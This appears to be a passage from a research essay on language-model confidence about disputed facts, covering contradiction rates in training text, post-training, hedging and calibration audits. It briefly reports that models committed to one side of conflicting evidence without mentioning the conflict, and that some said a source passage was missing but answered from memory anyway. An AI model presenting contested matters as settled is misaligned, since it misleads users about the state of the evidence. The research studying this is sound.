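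Another problem with using the static facts as a baseline is that most concern obscure subjects. Without a helpful passage in the prompt, the models answered only 9–13% of them correctly. The models were probably unsure about these facts because they had never learned them. Comparing disputable facts with static facts that the models knew well might give a larger difference.

Since all the disputable questions come from controversial articles, the dataset mostly contains the two easy cases, where sensitivity and contradiction are either both present or both absent. A more informative test would be whether confidence falls as the number of reversals rises within the disputable group. But reversals are only a rough substitute for the contradiction rate, because two editors can reverse the same word twenty times while nearly every other text gives the same answer.

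The models also changed their answers less readily on disputable facts than on static ones. When the prompt contained a passage with a different answer, Llama-2 adopted that answer for 78.4% of static facts but 63.8% of disputable ones. The figures were 70.5% and 62.5% for Mistral, and 61.5% and 59.5% for Qwen2. Here the models seem slightly less confident about disputable facts and yet less likely to change their answers, though one might expect an evenly divided model to change easily. This fits the earlier evidence that confidence and stability differ.

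However, the results depend on the dataset. According to *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026), results on another benchmark, MULAN, showed the opposite pattern, with facts that change over time easier to update than static ones. One possible reason is that DynamicQA identifies changing facts by counting edits, so it includes many facts that never changed. Using reversals to identify disputable facts could similarly mislabel some of them.

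### Newer studies of disputed subjects

In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) tested models on 12 health claims that were clearly false, exaggerated, or broadly reasonable but worded too absolutely. Each model chose one of seven positions, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and stated its confidence. For two models, Qi and Lerman compared the stated confidence with the spread of probability over the seven positions. The two measures differed substantially in Qwen3.5-9B but were close in Llama-3.3-70B. A prediction about confidence could therefore appear right or wrong depending on which measure a researcher used.

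They also challenged the models with opposing evidence from sources of varying authority. None of the four models changed its position much on the clearly false claims, even though some concerned charged subjects such as genetically modified food and 5G. Grok-3 and Llama softened their positions slightly on those subjects when the opposing source had high authority, but neither reversed them. So a model can hold a fairly firm position on a charged subject when the science is one-sided. It's hard to say more, because they tested only four clearly false claims and didn't count the texts that support them.

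Confidence on political questions varies widely between models. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) made models vote for or against motions from three parliaments and measured how each model split its probability between the two words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were rarely unsure. Llama 2-7B was much less certain, especially about Dutch and Spanish motions, though it may be weaker in those languages. Llama 3-8B was moderately confident in all three parliaments. The topic evidently doesn't determine confidence by itself, so any prediction has to be for a particular model.

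Models may also sound sure when the evidence conflicts. *Polistemics* (2026) tested models on the positions of German and Dutch political parties, giving them passages to answer from. When the passages contradicted each other, models often committed to one without mentioning the disagreement. For two newer parties, BSW and BBB, they typically merged the contradictory evidence into a single position. When the relevant passage was missing, Qwen and Claude nearly always said so but then answered from memory anyway. A confident answer on a political subject is therefore weak evidence that the texts it draws on agree.

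Researchers can use climate science to vary the evidence within one sensitive subject. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) uses 8,094 statements from the latest assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, each with the confidence level that scientists gave it. If a model's confidence followed those levels, the subject's sensitivity alone could not explain the pattern. But the levels reflect how experts judge the evidence, not how many texts disagree. Scientists may have low confidence in a statement because few people have studied it, even if no text contradicts it.

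### What a prediction needs

Suppose the question is whether a city's minimum-wage rise reduced employment there. A researcher samples 100 passages that answer this question from the training corpus and finds 70 "no" answers and 30 "yes" answers. If "no" is the reference answer, the estimated contradiction rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 40% from sampling error alone.

Finding those 100 passages requires access to the corpus and a way to search for claims rather than exact strings. Strings are fairly easy to count. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* that some numbers are much more common than others in Dolma, an open training corpus, and that these frequencies affect a model's answers. But the wage claim could appear in thousands of different wordings, and a search that misses one side's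 usual phrases would give the wrong rate.

Copied text can change the contradiction rate considerably. Suppose 60 web pages support the reference answer and 40 contradict it, but 30 of the supporting pages are copies of one news agency story. Developers often remove duplicates before training. If they keep one copy, 31 supporting pages remain, and the contradiction rate rises from 40% to 56%. If they keep all 30, the model trains on every copy, even though a careful reader would count the story once. The researcher therefore has to count mentions in the text the model was trained on, including any documents the developer repeated.

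A model may also give some sources more weight than others, as happened in the experiments on newspaper and novel styles, where the difference was roughly 0.36 on the logit scale. At a contradiction rate of 30%, a difference of that size would change the confidence predicted by frequency matching from 0.70 to 0.77 if it favoured the reference answer, or to 0.62 if it favoured the rival.

The claim must also be true or false. "The minimum wage should rise" expresses a policy preference, so it has no reference answer and no contradiction rate in the sense used here. The parliamentary motions have the same problem. A researcher could count arguments for and against a policy, but the count would describe the balance of opinion.

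Even a factual question may be too vague. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) gives the example "Where is the bank?", which could be about money or a river. In the wage example, "employment" could mean the number of jobs or the number of hours worked. If the question is about jobs and 12 of the 30 contradicting passages are about hours, the researcher should exclude those 12, which lowers the rate from 30% to about 20% (18 of 88). The prompt should then also specify jobs, or the model may answer a different question from the one the researcher counted passages for.

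### A worked prediction

Allowing for these problems, suppose the researcher puts the contradiction rate between 20% and 40%. The slope *b* from the earlier regression says how strongly confidence responds to the balance of mentions, and here it is assumed to lie between 0.7 and 1.3. With one rival answer and no effect of sensitivity, the prediction is

logit(*q*) = *b*·logit(1 − *c*).

The lowest confidence comes from the highest contradiction rate, 40%, and the weakest slope, 0.7. Logit(0.60) is 0.41, and multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.28, or a confidence of 0.57. The highest confidence comes from a rate of 20% and a slope of 1.3. Logit(0.80) is 1.39, and multiplying by 1.3 gives 1.80, or a confidence of 0.86.

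| Contradiction rate | *b* = 0.7 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Before any effect of post-training, the predicted confidence is therefore between 0.57 and 0.86. This range applies to the correct share, or to the plain probability if the model puts almost all of its probability on the two answers.

The range for *b* is illustrative. The measured curves don't show the slope for invented facts at contradiction rates between 0 and 50%, and the slopes of 0.6 to 0.8 calculated from Krestnikov's results are for mathematics at higher rates. A better count of the texts would narrow the prediction more than a better estimate of *b* would. Predicted confidence would still range from 0.60 to 0.80 if *b* were known to be exactly 1, but only from 0.64 to 0.75 if the contradiction rate were known to be exactly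 30%.

The full range is wide enough to hide a large effect of sensitivity. Its ends are about 1.5 apart on the logit scale, three times the shift of 0.5 used to illustrate *g* earlier. If contradiction alone would give a confidence of 0.80 and sensitivity lowered it to 0.60, the result would still fall inside the range. A measurement of 0.70 would fit the contradiction explanation but give it little support.

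### How post-training moves the range

Post-training can make a model favor one of two answers more strongly. Lovering and colleagues gave models problems such as drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. The correct probability of red is just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. The researchers also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models and concluded that instruction tuning concentrates probability too heavily on a few answers.

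Instruction tuning also moved probability from other text to the two colours. For the marble problems, their combined probability rose from 0.38 to 0.80 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.54 to 1.00 in Gemma 2 27B. A shift like this can raise the plain probability of an answer without changing its correct share.

These experiments put the proportions in the prompt, so they don't show what happens to proportions learned from contradictory training text. The comparison between tuned and base models is also imperfect, because only the tuned models were told to match the numbers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones. The direction of the effect still fits the argument that post-training rewards a best guess.

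Other kinds of training can reduce confidence. Nikas and colleagues fine-tuned models while discouraging changes to their activations except along a few directions associated with ambiguous sentences. This improved calibration, mainly by reducing overconfidence, and had little effect on accuracy. A developer could therefore lower a model's confidence on many subjects without treating any of them as sensitive.

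If post-training triples the log-odds between the two answers, the reference answer's probability range of 0.57 to 0.86 becomes 0.70 to nearly 1. If post-training instead keeps their relative odds the same but moves a fifth of the total probability to replies such as "experts disagree", the range becomes 0.46 to 0.69. Both adjustments are hypothetical but plausible, and they move the prediction in opposite directions. A useful prediction for a chatbot therefore requires measuring the effect of its own post-training, preferably on neutral facts as well as sensitive ones.

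How much a chatbot hedges can change separately from its learned confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that samples several answers to each question, converts their agreement into a phrase expressing uncertainty, and fine-tunes the model to include that phrase. This is meant to make the model hedge more accurately without changing the probabilities it assigns to answers. If it works as intended, a chatbot could start hedging on the minimum wage while its learned confidence stayed the same.

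Without such training, hedging is a poor guide to uncertainty. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones, but using hedges to separate right from wrong answers gave a score of only 0.56, where 0.50 is chance. Counting words like "perhaps" is therefore not a good way to test a prediction of learned confidence.

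Post-training can also change how a model responds to conflicting evidence in the prompt. Kim and colleagues tested two models before and after instruction tuning, using prompts that contradicted what the models had learned. Pythia-6.9B gave the answer it had learned 86.8% of the time before tuning and 18.3% afterwards. Olmo-7B went from 55.1% to 21.4%. In their small models, changing only the amount of contradiction in the post-training data shifted the preference between learned answers and the prompt. The answers of a chatbot that searches the web may therefore depend much more on the pages it finds than on the contradiction rate in its pretraining text. Researchers should turn off search when testing the prediction.

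### Reading a result outside the range

Suppose a base model gives the reference answer a correct share of 0.45, below the predicted minimum of 0.57. A different slope can't explain this, because with one rival and a contradiction rate under 50%, any positive *b* gives a share above 0.50. The contradiction rate might really be 55%, perhaps because the developer removed duplicates. Or it might be 30%, with each contradicting mention weighing nearly three times as much as a supporting one. Sensitivity could also explain the result, but only if it favoured the rival answer.

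If 0.45 is the plain probability instead, a simpler explanation is that the model could be giving about a third of its probability to other text and splitting the rest 70–30 between the answers, as frequency matching predicts. The share given to other text might reflect caution about a sensitive subject, or just a prompt that allows many continuations.

A confidence of 0.95 would be too high for frequency matching at a contradiction rate of 30%. It would require a slope of about 3.5, which post-training might produce. But 0.95 would fit frequency matching if the true contradiction rate were 5%. The model could then be reflecting a corpus in which nearly all the texts agree, though someone who expects models to be unsure about controversial subjects might call it overconfident.

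Automated audits can make this mistake when they apply one standard to every contested topic. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) prompts an auditing model to look for topics on which another model states contested claims without hedging. The prompt sets the expected hedging rate for a well-calibrated model at 67% or more on such topics. Its examples include whether seed oils cause inflammation and what caused the collapse of Bronze Age societies. The evidence may be much more divided on one of these questions than on the other, so the same amount of hedging is unlikely to be right for both. An audit based on the contradiction rate would set a separate expectation for each question, but as a test of accuracy it would be wrong wherever a falsehood is common in the corpus.

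Neutral disputes can help explain why results on charged topics fall outside the predicted range. The researcher could find neutral questions with similar estimated contradiction rates, such as disagreements over the dates of medieval titles, and test the same model on them. If those results also fall outside the range, the slope probably doesn't transfer or the counting method is wrong. If only the charged results do, sensitivity becomes a more likely cause, but charged subjects may also have more organised opposing claims, different sources and more disputes about neighbouring facts, any of which could explain the difference.

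An unexpected result is even weaker evidence about outside incentives. A company might train a chatbot to be guarded about immigration because it fears bad publicity or legal trouble, or because it thinks balanced answers are more helpful. Any of these motives could produce the same confidence score, and so could general training against guessing.

Pressure from a user is easier to test because an experimenter can add or remove it. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gives models a climate claim with a description of the evidence, and in some prompts the user also insists that the evidence is weak. The claim and the evidence stay the same, so a consistent difference in confidence between the two prompts can be attributed to the pressure. The nearest equivalent for a developer's incentives is to measure the model's confidence before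 and after a stage of post-training and find out what that stage rewarded. That could show that the training changed the model's confidence, but finding out why the company chose that training would require other evidence, such as internal documents.
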